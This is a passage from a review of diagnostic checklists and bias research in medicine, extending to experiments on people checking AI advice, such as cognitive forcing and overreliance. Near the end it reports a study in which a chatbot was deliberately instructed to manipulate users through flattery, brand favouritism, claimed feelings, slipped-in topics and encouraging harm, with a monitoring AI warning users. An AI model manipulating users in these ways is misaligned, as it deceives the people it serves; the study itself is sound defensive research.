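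Participants in the two studies may also have put in different amounts of effort. In the 2013 study, the fellows spent an average of 63 seconds on each check with the list. In the 2019 study, the first-year residents spent an average of 31 seconds and the cardiology trainees 11, across all three instructions. Eleven seconds is very little time to re-examine six features of an ECG, and a content checklist, like the SLOW prompts, cannot help if people click past it.

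### Normal ECGs and false alarms

A checklist that prompts doctors to look for abnormalities might lead them to see some in healthy patients. Researchers in Rotterdam tested this with 42 first-year general practice residents. The residents read nine ECGs: three normal, three with a common, easily recognised rhythm disorder, and three with signs of poor blood supply to the heart, which are harder to spot. A week later they read the same ECGs again, without being told they were the same. This time, half used the bias list from the 2019 trial and half used a content checklist from Dutch medical training.

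Average accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.55 in the first round and, in the second, 0.61 with the bias list and 0.63 with the content checklist. Neither the overall improvement nor the difference between the checklists was significant. No group read the ECGs twice without help, so familiarity could explain the whole gain. Residents were also faster the second time, which fits that explanation.

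On the normal ECGs, accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.68 with the bias list and to 0.73 with the content checklist. Neither list caused visible overcorrection, whereas the Japanese students did worse on easy cases. However, the residents were already cautious. More than 90% of their wrong treatment choices for patients with a normal ECG or the common rhythm disorder were referrals to a cardiologist, and the checklists did not change this.

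The bias list may have had a different benefit, making residents' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. In the first round, accuracy accounted for 14% of the variation in confidence between residents. In the second, it accounted for 59% among users of the bias list and 32% among users of the content checklist. However, each group had only about 20 people, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy did not shrink significantly. The residents also knew the content checklist from their training and may have used it from memory in the first round.

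### When the right diagnosis is missing from the list

A list of diagnoses may omit the correct one. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, measured what happens when it does. They asked 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients, all short of breath, like the patient in the hospital example. The same actor played every patient in short videos, and students could choose from 30 tests, such as heart sounds, an ECG or a chest X-ray.

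Thirty students had no aid and entered only a final diagnosis. Another 31 received a generic prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and then rank them. The remaining 29 received the same prompt and an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses. The researchers made two versions of this list, each with the correct diagnoses for three of the patients but not for the other three, so every student's list was misleading for half of the cases. They warned these students that the correct diagnosis might not be on the list.

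| Aid | Final diagnosis correct | Student wrote down the correct diagnosis as a possibility | Mean confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | not applicable | 59 | 2:59 |
| Generic prompt | 0.53 | 0.69 | 65 | 3:28 |
| List without the correct diagnosis | 0.43 | 0.66 | 68 | 4:20 |
| List with the correct diagnosis | 0.75 | 0.89 | 73 | 3:52 |

When the list contained the correct diagnosis, students did better than those without an aid by 23 percentage points, after adjustment for case difficulty (95% confidence interval 11 to 34). With the generic prompt, the gain was four points, which was not significant. The advantage for content was much clearer than in the Japanese experiment, and in both experiments the successful lists contained the correct diagnosis.

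When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, students did slightly worse than those without an aid, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.602). The adjusted estimate was a loss of three points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15 to a gain of nine. The experiment therefore neither establishes that an incomplete list misleads people nor rules out substantial harm. Comparing these students with those given only the generic prompt better isolates the list's effect, because both groups received that prompt. Accuracy was 0.43 with the incomplete list and 0.53 with the prompt alone, though the confidence intervals overlap.

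Students' own lists of possible diagnoses help explain the benefit. When the printed list included the correct diagnosis, 89% of students' lists did too, compared with 69% after the prompt alone, so the printed list supplied a diagnosis that many students would not have thought of. Students given an incomplete list wrote down the correct diagnosis almost as often (66%) as those given the prompt alone, but they settled on it less often. The printed alternatives may have drawn them away from it, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

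Students with a list did not order more tests, so this experiment did not support the concern about needless testing. They did take longer, and their confidence rose by about ten points with either version of the list, a significant increase in both cases. Students with the incomplete list were therefore more confident than those without an aid, but no more accurate. Similarly, a doctor checking an AI's diagnosis against such a list might go through all 17 entries, find nothing that fits better, and accept the diagnosis with more confidence, even though the patient's actual disease is not on the list.

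A content checklist is therefore only as good as its coverage, the share of real errors that its items address. Sibbald and colleagues described a similar limit of their ECG checklist in 2015. They thought the approach suited tasks whose important features experts know in advance, such as reading an ECG or a chest X-ray, but not an office visit for general fatigue, where almost anything might be relevant.

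### Diagnosis lists with real patients

Researchers at the University of Iowa tried a slightly modified version of Ely's diagnosis lists on patients in an emergency department and a same-day clinic. Seven doctors worked as usual and saw 47 patients. Another seven saw 53 patients and, after taking each patient's history and examining them, read aloud a list of possible causes of the complaint, usually in front of the patient. The lists averaged 22 entries and took 80 seconds to read. A month later, the researchers checked the patients' records and telephoned many of the patients to find out which diagnoses had been wrong.

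Doctors who used the lists had an average error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for those who did not. The difference was not significant (p = 0.46), but the trial was far too small to show whether the lists reduce errors. The doctors made 17 errors in all, and the researchers calculated that they would have needed 230 patients in each group to detect a fall from 20% to 10%. Among emergency doctors alone, the difference was larger and significant (19.1% against 45.0%), but that result compares three doctors with two, and the researchers had not planned the analysis.

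Reading a list raised the average number of possible diagnoses the doctors had in mind from 4.3 to 6.5, but only one doctor went on to correct a wrong diagnosis. That doctor had blamed a patient's swollen legs on kidney failure, and after reading the list attributed the swelling to two of the patient's medicines. The swelling went away once the patient stopped taking them.

One correction among 53 patients is about 2%, so reading the lists cannot explain most of a gap of nearly seven points. Chance could explain it, or, as the researchers suggest, the doctors may have thought harder from the start because they knew a list was coming. If they did, part of the benefit came from having to check, not from what the list contained. The lists did little harm in this trial. No doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis after reading one, and the lists prompted additional testing in only one patient.

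### Pooled results

Content checklists seem to do better by the number of successful studies. Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, reviewed studies up to February 2022. Checklists of tasks reduced errors in five of seven studies, while checklists aimed at cognitive processes did so in four of ten.

However, their categories do not separate content checklists from bias prompts. The cognitive category includes both lists of diagnoses and bias prompts. The general checklist from the Japanese experiment counts as a task checklist because it tells doctors to take a history and examine the patient. Four of the five successful task studies also come from Sibbald's work on ECGs and heart examination, so they are closer to one line of evidence than to five. AHRQ's brief concludes more cautiously that content checklists seem more promising but the evidence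 is thin.

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 medical students and professionals. The results varied widely, but much of the variation disappeared when Staal and colleagues removed three studies in which participants had trained with the tool before the test. In the remaining studies, the tools improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29), so the average person using a tool would do better than about 58% of people without one. Staal and colleagues call the improvement small but clinically important and think that hospitals could use such tools routinely, although they want larger studies in clinical practice.

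An average benefit of this size is compatible with the many trials that found no benefit. A simple two-group trial needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The SLOW trial had 37 in each group, so its chance was roughly one in seven. The 2019 ECG trial had only about 20 doctors for each instruction, although each doctor read many ECGs.

The pooled figure does not show which kind of tool a designer should choose. Staal and colleagues defined the tools as anything meant to improve clinical reasoning, and found no significant differences between subgroups of studies. This is weak evidence that all the tools work equally well, because dividing 26 studies into subgroups leaves few in each, and the studies differ in their participants, cases and instructions to control groups. Any of these differences could hide a real advantage for content checklists or create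 a false one.

Diagnosis lists pose a further difficulty because their average effect depends on how often researchers include the right diagnosis. Kämmer and colleagues gave the same students the same kind of list and found either a large benefit or none, depending on which diagnoses it contained. An experiment in which every list includes the right diagnosis will therefore show a larger effect than the same lists would have in a clinic, where some patients have a disease that isn't on the list.

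## Studies of whether diagnostic errors come from bias or from missing knowledge

If a doctor has anchored on a flare-up of lung disease, noticing this helps her only if she knows that a pulmonary embolism can look the same. A warning that names a bias can therefore correct only the errors that people make despite knowing the right alternative, and researchers disagree about how common those errors are.

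Croskerry thinks most diagnostic errors come from bias. Geoffrey Norman, who studies clinical reasoning at McMaster University, and Sherbino, who worked with him on the seminar trials, attribute more of them to gaps in knowledge. If Norman and Sherbino are right, bias seminars fail because they teach doctors to look for flaws in their thinking when the errors come from missing knowledge.

### The two positions

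In *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, Croskerry and Campbell (2021) distinguish a doctor who knows too little about a disease from one who knows it in detail but never considers it. They blame biases for the failure to consider a known disease, which they argue is far more common and more damaging than ignorance. They believe medical schools teach doctors "what to think" but neglect "how to think", and therefore want cognitive science to become part of core medical training.

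Norman and Sherbino accept that both bias and missing knowledge contribute to errors. But they argue that nobody has established how often biases cause errors in practice, and that a doctor needs clinical knowledge to correct an error whatever caused it. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, describe fast thinking as retrieving possible diagnoses, largely from experience, and slow thinking as applying formal knowledge. On that description, both kinds of thinking can fail when a doctor lacks the relevant knowledge, and slowing down does not supply it.

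In three experiments, participants who had to work as quickly as possible were as accurate as those who had to be careful and thorough. If bias from fast thinking caused most errors and slow thinking corrected them, the hurried participants should have made more mistakes. Only severe time pressure, with repeated reminders that they were falling behind, increased novices' errors. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, found that residents averaged 115 seconds on correct diagnoses and 129 on wrong ones. That difference is weak evidence against bias, since hard cases take longer and go wrong more often whatever the cause.

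Norman and Sherbino also expect errors to fall as doctors learn more. Senior residents do usually make fewer errors than junior ones, but this doesn't refute Croskerry's position, which also allows for knowledge to matter. Among practising doctors, most studies find that accuracy declines slightly with age, which fits poorly with the idea that experience keeps adding useful knowledge.

### Reviews of cases that went wrong

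Much of the evidence for bias comes from reviews of known errors. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) analysed 100 errors found through autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. According to the magazine The Hospitalist, it attributed 74% to errors in cognitive reasoning. The most common of these was premature closure, the failure to consider reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis. Inadequate knowledge was uncommon. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* (Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie, 2023) still relies on this study for its estimate that about three-quarters of diagnostic failures have a cognitive origin.

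However, the reviewers' "cognitive" category covered more than bias. It included faulty perception and misjudging the importance of a finding, which a doctor may do because she doesn't know what the finding means. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, discuss one of the 100 cases. A doctor wrongly diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a patient whose high white-cell count came from a bone marrow disorder. The reviewers classified this as a reasoning flaw because the doctor had given the count too much weight. But the doctor may have known of the disorder without knowing that it could look like this, and the review did not establish why the doctor misjudged the count.

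Croskerry and Campbell examined 30 serious diagnostic failures from two emergency departments to find out why they happened. They gathered information about conditions at the time and guided each doctor through a detailed reflection on the case. They identified 25 different biases on 168 occasions, between five and six per case on average. Anchoring was the most common, occurring 16 times. They found definite knowledge gaps in only five cases.

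One of those five involved a resident who apparently did not know that a patient with a normal chest X-ray can still have a pulmonary embolism. The warning "Beware of anchoring" would not have given him that knowledge. The instruction "Rule out pulmonary embolism" might not have helped either, because he could have looked at the X-ray and believed he had ruled it out.

In *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm*, Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues (2012) selected patients for breathlessness rather than for known diagnostic errors. Four expert internists reviewed the records of 247 patients, treated by 72 physicians in five Dutch hospitals, and used a questionnaire to identify faults in reasoning. The researchers then related those faults to diagnostic errors and harm. Because the sample included patients who had been diagnosed correctly, the researchers could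 see whether the same faults also occurred in those cases.

Norman and Sherbino cite this review as evidence that insufficient knowledge causes some faults, and point out that it did not show that biases cause error. But medical records are a poor source of evidence about bias. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), an article that disputes Norman's position, notes that doctors rarely document the steps of their reasoning and may not be aware of them. Croskerry and Campbell also object that an earlier record review by Zwaan's group, which attributed errors to missing knowledge, treated lacking knowledge and failing to apply it as one category, even though the dispute is about the difference between them.

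### Whether experts can recognise a bias

All these reviews assume that an expert can look at a case and tell which bias was present. *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption with 37 physicians. Each read eight accounts of how a doctor had worked up a patient and chose from a list the biases they thought were present. The evidence in each account fitted two diagnoses about equally well. In half the accounts the outcome implied that the doctor's diagnosis was correct, and in the other half that it was wrong.

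The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied an error, although the doctor's reasoning was the same in both versions. They reported each individual bias between 73% and 125% more often when the outcome implied an error. They also failed to agree on which biases were present. Agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

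Zwaan and colleagues recruited these physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so the physicians were already familiar with the subject. But the cases were ambiguous, which made the task hard. Experts might agree more about blatant examples, or after interviewing the doctor concerned, as Croskerry and Campbell did.

Some of the disagreement may come from the labels. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* treats the two as distinct mechanisms, but the same behaviour can fit both. Suppose the doctor with the breathless patient decides early that the cause is a flare-up, then orders only tests for lung disease. One reviewer could call this anchoring, another confirmation bias and a third premature closure, and each could defend the choice.

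### Hindsight in a catalogue of biases

Anyone who compiles a list of biases from past failures has the same problem with hindsight. Once a reviewer knows that the patient had an embolism, every step towards the flare-up diagnosis can look like bias. If the patient had really had a flare-up, the same steps would look like efficient practice, and nobody would send the case for review. Because reviewers see the shortcut only when it failed, a designer cannot learn from their list how often the shortcut leads to the right answer, or how much harm a warning against it might do.

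In Zwaan's experiment, about half of the biases that physicians reported after a bad outcome (1.70 of 3.45) were reported only because the outcome was bad. If reviewers of real errors inflate their counts to a similar extent, a bias may appear often in a catalogue because experts find it easy to see in hindsight, rather than because it causes many errors.

Croskerry and Campbell distinguish hindsight, which they consider a normal part of learning from experience, from hindsight bias, which distorts how people see the past. They think an objective and knowledgeable assessor can keep the distortion small, but Zwaan's results suggest that knowing a lot about biases does not protect an assessor from it. Croskerry and Campbell call all 168 biases they identified "probable" because nobody can observe a bias directly. However, they do not report checking whether independent assessors would have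 found the same biases, and they had no comparison group of correct diagnoses.

A record of missed diagnoses is more reliable than a record of biases. If a scan confirms an embolism and the notes show that the doctor diagnosed a flare-up, two reviewers should agree on what the doctor missed even if they disagree about why. Hindsight can still make the embolism seem more obvious than it was at the time, but past failures give designers better evidence for a content checklist than for a bias list.

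### Inducing a bias and testing reflection

Experimenters can avoid the problem of hindsight by creating the conditions for a bias and comparing doctors who face those conditions with doctors who don't. Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues in Rotterdam did this with availability bias in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). They asked 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents to assess the diagnoses given for six cases. The residents then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled cases they had just seen but had different correct diagnoses.

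Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on cases that looked like ones they had recently seen and 2.19 on the others. They also gave the earlier, now wrong, diagnosis twice as often when they had recently seen it. A recent case can therefore mislead doctors, but first-year residents showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.03 on the look-alike cases and 1.42 on the others.

The residents then diagnosed the four look-alike cases again using structured reflection. In this procedure, a doctor lists the findings that support her diagnosis, those that contradict it, and those she would expect but cannot find. She does the same for each alternative and then decides which diagnosis is most likely. For the breathless patient, wheezing would support a flare-up, but breathlessness that persists after the wheezing clears would count against it.

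Reflection raised the second-year residents' average from 1.55 to 2.03, close to their score on cases that did not follow a misleading one. It also raised the first-year residents' average, from 2.03 to 2.31, although the earlier cases had not misled them. This suggests that reflection did more than remove availability bias. No group reconsidered the cases without the reflection procedure, so part of the gain may have come simply from taking a second look.

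Structured reflection mostly requires a doctor to recall what she knows about several diseases and compare it with the patient's case. It requires her to examine her biases only indirectly, if at all. Norman and Sherbino therefore count it as a knowledge strategy, and they consider its benefits fairly consistent. However, a large experiment with a similar procedure found no benefit.

Knowledge also seems to affect who benefits from reflection. In another of Mamede's experiments, careful analysis improved residents' diagnoses of complex cases but not medical students'. The *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* suggests that reflection may require adequate background knowledge to work.

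### Teaching doctors to tell similar diseases apart

If missing knowledge makes doctors vulnerable to bias, teaching them about the relevant diseases should protect them even if nobody mentions bias. *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with 91 second-year residents from eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. The researchers taught discriminating features, which are findings that point strongly to one disease and so help distinguish it from others that look similar.

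The researchers randomly assigned each resident to a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. Residents diagnosed each practice case, then filled in a table of findings for and against each alternative diagnosis, much as in structured reflection. Finally, they compared their tables with ones that four expert internists had completed and underlined the discriminating features they had overlooked.

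A week later, the residents took part in what they believed were two separate studies. In the first, they rated how likely the diagnoses given for five cases were to be correct. One of the five was meant to mislead them. Each resident was randomly assigned a case of either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. In the second, they diagnosed six new cases, three resembling inflammatory bowel disease and three resembling hepatitis, though none of the six patients had either disease.

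Residents who had just seen the hepatitis case were at risk of diagnosing hepatitis in the three new patients with jaundice. Those who had practised on jaundice the week before knew what to look for, while the others had spent the same two hours comparing diagnoses for diarrhoea. Since both groups had practised careful comparison, a general habit of it cannot explain any difference between them.

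The table groups the average scores by whether a resident had trained on the diseases. A score of 1 means every diagnosis was correct.

| Test cases | Trained on this group of diseases | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Resembled the misleading case | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Did not resemble the misleading case | 0.41 | 0.36 |

On cases that resembled an earlier misleading one, residents with the relevant training scored 0.40 and the others 0.24 (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.05 to 0.27). Residents without the relevant training also gave the misleading diagnosis twice as often. When no similar case had come before, the two groups scored 0.41 and 0.36, and the difference was not significant. The training protected residents only on the diseases they had studied, so two hours of practice on diarrhoea did not protect them from a misleading case of hepatitis.

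Mamede and colleagues conclude that knowledge counteracted the bias. Their figures are also consistent with a simpler interpretation, that training made residents better at diagnosing the diseases they had studied, whether or not they had seen a misleading case. The relevant training improved diagnostic accuracy by 16 percentage points after a misleading case and by five otherwise. To establish that it protected against bias in particular, the researchers would need to show that the 11-point difference between those gains was not due to chance.

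The trial's comparison of overall scores is in effect a test of that gap, because every resident had trained for only three of the six test cases. The p-value was 0.17, so the gap could easily be due to chance. On either interpretation, the residents improved because they knew more about the diseases, and they received no warning about bias.

Despite the improvement, residents with the relevant training still made many errors, scoring only 0.40 on cases that the researchers had chosen to be difficult. Only 91 of the 232 eligible residents completed the study, and they may have been more motivated than the rest.

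### Doctors who already know more

A companion study examined differences in knowledge that doctors already had. Mamede and colleagues used a similar method to induce availability bias in 62 residents in Rotterdam, who diagnosed eight cases, four of them similar to cases they had just seen. The residents then took a rapid knowledge test. For each disease, 24 findings appeared on a screen one at a time, and they had up to two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to the disease. The researchers split the residents into two equal groups by their accuracy on the discriminating features.

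On the four look-alike cases, residents in the better-informed group gave the misleading diagnosis an average of 0.35 times, compared with 0.97 in the less-informed group. On the other four cases, the averages were 0.52 and 0.61, not a significant difference. The two groups had similar amounts of clinical experience. Both spent about 79 seconds on each look-alike case, so the better-informed residents did not avoid the bias by thinking longer.

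Both groups spent about four seconds longer on the look-alike cases than on the others. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the residents may have sensed a problem without training in bias, but that only those with the right knowledge could resolve it. If so, a generic warning to be careful would add little, because the residents were already hesitating.

The researchers could not randomly assign knowledge, so the better-informed residents may have differed in other ways, such as general ability. The knowledge test also came straight after the cases, so the cases may have influenced the answers. A later experiment with 68 Dutch residents avoided this problem by testing knowledge a week beforehand. The researchers induced anchoring by putting distracting findings in some versions of the cases. Better-informed residents again gave the wrong diagnosis less often on those versions, although they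 took as long as the others and were no more confident.

### What remains in dispute

The hardest case to classify is a doctor who knows what a pulmonary embolism is but doesn't think of it. Croskerry and Campbell would blame a bias, since she had the knowledge and failed to apply it. Mamede's rapid test measures how strongly a doctor associates a disease with its findings, and by that standard she may have a knowledge gap even if she could answer an exam question about embolism. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as knowledge, which more experiments will not settle.

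The cause of a diagnostic error affects what a warning should say. If a doctor has the knowledge but a bias keeps her from using it, a prompt to reconsider might be enough. If she only weakly associates breathlessness with pulmonary embolism, she needs a prompt that mentions embolism, or training that strengthens the association. "Rule out pulmonary embolism" could help in both cases, if she knows how to rule it out.

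The two sides are closer in principle than their argument suggests. The *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* notes that Croskerry's account of debiasing requires "the appropriate knowledge of solutions". Mamede has written with both Croskerry and Norman. Croskerry and colleagues, including Mamede, say that successful debiasing depends on a doctor's prior knowledge and experience as well as thinking habits.

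Croskerry and Campbell still differ greatly from Norman and Sherbino on how often bias and missing knowledge each cause diagnostic errors in practice. One review found 213 studies of cognitive bias in medicine. Croskerry and Campbell object that 77% of them used hypothetical cases, without the fatigue, interruptions and uncertainty of a real emergency department. Norman and Sherbino object that only 15 examined the role of bias in diagnostic error, and that those 15 covered just seven biases.

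Written cases could understate the harm from bias. They give a doctor all the information she needs. In a clinic she has to ask for it, and a wrong first impression may stop her from asking. Knowing that a finding distinguishes an embolism from a flare-up doesn't help her if she never looks for it. Mamede and colleagues make this point about their own experiments.

However, experimenters cannot always produce the bias. Staal and colleagues used Mamede's method with 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States and found no significant effect. A single recent case may influence doctors too little to explain many errors, although a doctor in a busy clinic may see several similar patients in a row.

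The training also has unknown limits. Mamede and colleagues tested residents with moderate experience, one week after a single session, on two groups of diseases. More experienced doctors may gain less, and the researchers expect doctors to need repeated sessions to keep the benefit. Because the protection does not carry over from one group of diseases to another, a hospital would need separate exercises for each common complaint. Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie estimate that headache alone has about 300 possible causes.

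## Experiments with people who review AI advice

Doctors in the clinical trials were mostly checking their own first impressions. Someone reviewing an AI system's suggestion is checking the system's answer, and may not have formed one of her own. Unlike a seminar teacher, the designer of the interface can control when she sees the suggestion and what she must do beforehand. Most experimenters have used that control to add a delay or a compulsory action. Their interfaces are usually generic, because they don't mention any bias or any feature of the case, but many of them do force the reviewer to wait or act.

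### The first experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, citing Croskerry (2003). They wanted to reduce overreliance, the acceptance of wrong AI advice, because explanations had failed to reduce it. They suspected that people form a general opinion of the AI's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation improves that opinion. Designers had assumed instead that people would read each explanation and notice faulty reasoning.

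They recruited 260 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 199 of them for the analysis. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour, each from about ten options. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for three-quarters of the meals. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else, so a participant who studied the photograph might catch the mistake.

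Two ordinary interfaces showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The researchers compared them with three forcing designs:

- In the on-demand design, participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
- In the update design, participants made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
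- In the waiting design, a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image. The researchers hoped that participants would form their own hypothesis in the meantime.

Some participants also worked without AI. The table combines the two ordinary interfaces and the three forcing designs.

| Outcome | No AI | Ordinary interfaces | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
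| Correct ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice of ingredient followed | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Ingredient and substitute both correct, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Ingredient and substitute both correct, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time without forcing and 48% of the time with forcing. For those same meals, people removed the correct ingredient 27% of the time with forcing, compared with 49% when they had no AI. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

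Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. A gain of 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have added almost five points overall, but the two averages differ by only one. Participants under forcing must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they removed the correct ingredient from about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% under the ordinary interfaces. This estimate is rough, and the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the same forcing would lower overall accuracy wherever the AI was wrong in fewer than about one case in five.

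The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no strong reason to choose one over the others. It shows that a forcing step can reduce overreliance without telling people what kind of mistake to look for. However, participants could see the evidence for themselves and needed no special training to recognise rice or bread.

### Who dislikes forcing, and who benefits

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, though not significantly. But participants who gave an interface higher ratings for trust and preference tended to perform worse with it when the AI was wrong.

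Buçinca and colleagues warn that users may resist systems that force them to think. Riva, interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects professionals in fields such as healthcare and law to be more tolerant than consumers, who typically abandon demanding products.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort, and split participants at the median. Their conclusion that forcing mostly helped people with a high need for cognition depends on the outcome considered. When the AI was wrong, accuracy in choosing both the ingredient and the substitute rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, and only the first increase was significant. Accuracy in choosing the ingredient alone rose significantly in both groups, from 8% to 29% in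 the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group.

People who enjoyed thinking also overrelied on the AI. With the ordinary interfaces, they followed its wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people who enjoyed thinking less, who more often made a different mistake of their own. Forcing reduced these rates to 57% and 37%. Those who enjoyed thinking may have had more to gain from forcing partly because they had relied on the AI more.

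A designer could use cognitive forcing only when it is likely to help. Buçinca and colleagues suggest predicting those cases from the AI's uncertainty and the user's motivation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also treats need for cognition as an important difference between users when deciding how to support them. In a hospital, two doctors might then see different safeguards beside the same diagnosis.

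### Partial explanations

Another way to make people think is to withhold part of the explanation. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 others to correct spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. The researchers expected a partial explanation to engage people by making them work out the rest.

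Partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits poorly with the theory that effort itself protects people from relying on wrong answers. A simpler account is that full explanations made the answers easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 from five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

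The doctor with the breathless patient may be in a worse position than someone checking a path. The AI could explain its diagnosis of a lung disease flare-up by accurately listing the patient's wheezing and history, without helping the doctor judge whether the patient also has a clot.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied longer pieces of work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, for which an AI had prepared a plan and a draft. Three of the five outputs contained deliberate errors. Before judging whether each output was ready to use, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Others had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both exercises and a fourth did neither.

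The assumptions exercise is closer to a content checklist than anything in the meals experiment, because its questions came from the specific plan under review. The language model GPT-4o wrote the plan, the questions, and a false option for each step, so the questions could leave out an assumption that GPT-4o had failed to identify in the plan.

People who did the assumptions exercise accepted flawed output least often, and those who did the what-if exercise accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions exercise because it had the lowest overreliance without adding to people's reported mental load, but the evidence that it is better than no exercise is weaker than their recommendation implies. Combining the exercises did not help further,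 and participants rated the what-if exercise as more helpful even though it was less effective.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, appears to contradict the first. In the raw results, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback and the what-if group the least. In the adjusted results, this order is exactly reversed, and the assumptions group's odds of being accurate are less than half those of the group with no exercise. Flawed drafts were also harder to judge in the raw results but easier in the adjusted ones. If the researchers accidentally coded wrong answers as right ones in the second analysis, that would explain all of these reversals, and the assumptions exercise would then have a significant advantage over no exercise. Without a correction or a replication, neither analysis is strong evidence.

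### Forcing and prejudice in AI advice

Forcing failed more clearly in a study of psychiatric emergencies by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) in *Scientific Reports*. The 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence with the help of biased AI recommendations. According to Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, none of three forcing designs reduced the influence of that bias, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition.

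The type of error may explain why. Participants in the meals experiment could spot an ingredient the AI had missed by looking at the photograph. But if an AI overestimates the risk of violence in patients from one ethnic group, its advice on any single patient may still look reasonable. The pattern appears only when someone compares many patients, and pausing over one case doesn't provide that comparison.

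Changing the advice itself worked better in an earlier experiment on a related decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) tested 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who had to send either medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged something about the case, without recommending an action, their decisions remained unbiased.

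Nobody in that experiment had to complete an extra step or hear about automation bias. The two studies used different participants and designs, so they don't establish that flags work better than forcing. But they do suggest asking, before adding safeguards to a system's recommendation, whether the system needs to recommend an action at all.

### Warnings that name what the AI is doing

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared advance warnings about several kinds of manipulation with warnings that named one kind as it seemed to occur. They asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and then research a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten of its 28 turns, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to manipulate the user in one of five ways:

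- flattering the user;
- favouring a particular brand;
- claiming human memories or feelings;
- slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised;
- encouraging something harmful.

The five manipulation patterns are behaviours of the AI, not biases of the user, but the design resembles a comparison between giving people a list of biases and warning them about a specific one. Two groups read a briefing on all five patterns before they began, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. For two other groups, a second AI model monitored the chat. When it flagged possible manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and displayed the name of the suspected pattern and a question about what the chatbot had just written. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

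The researchers measured how often people followed the chatbot's suggestion when it was steering them.

| Intervention | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on five patterns | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a written exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning at the time, dismissible | 53.7% |
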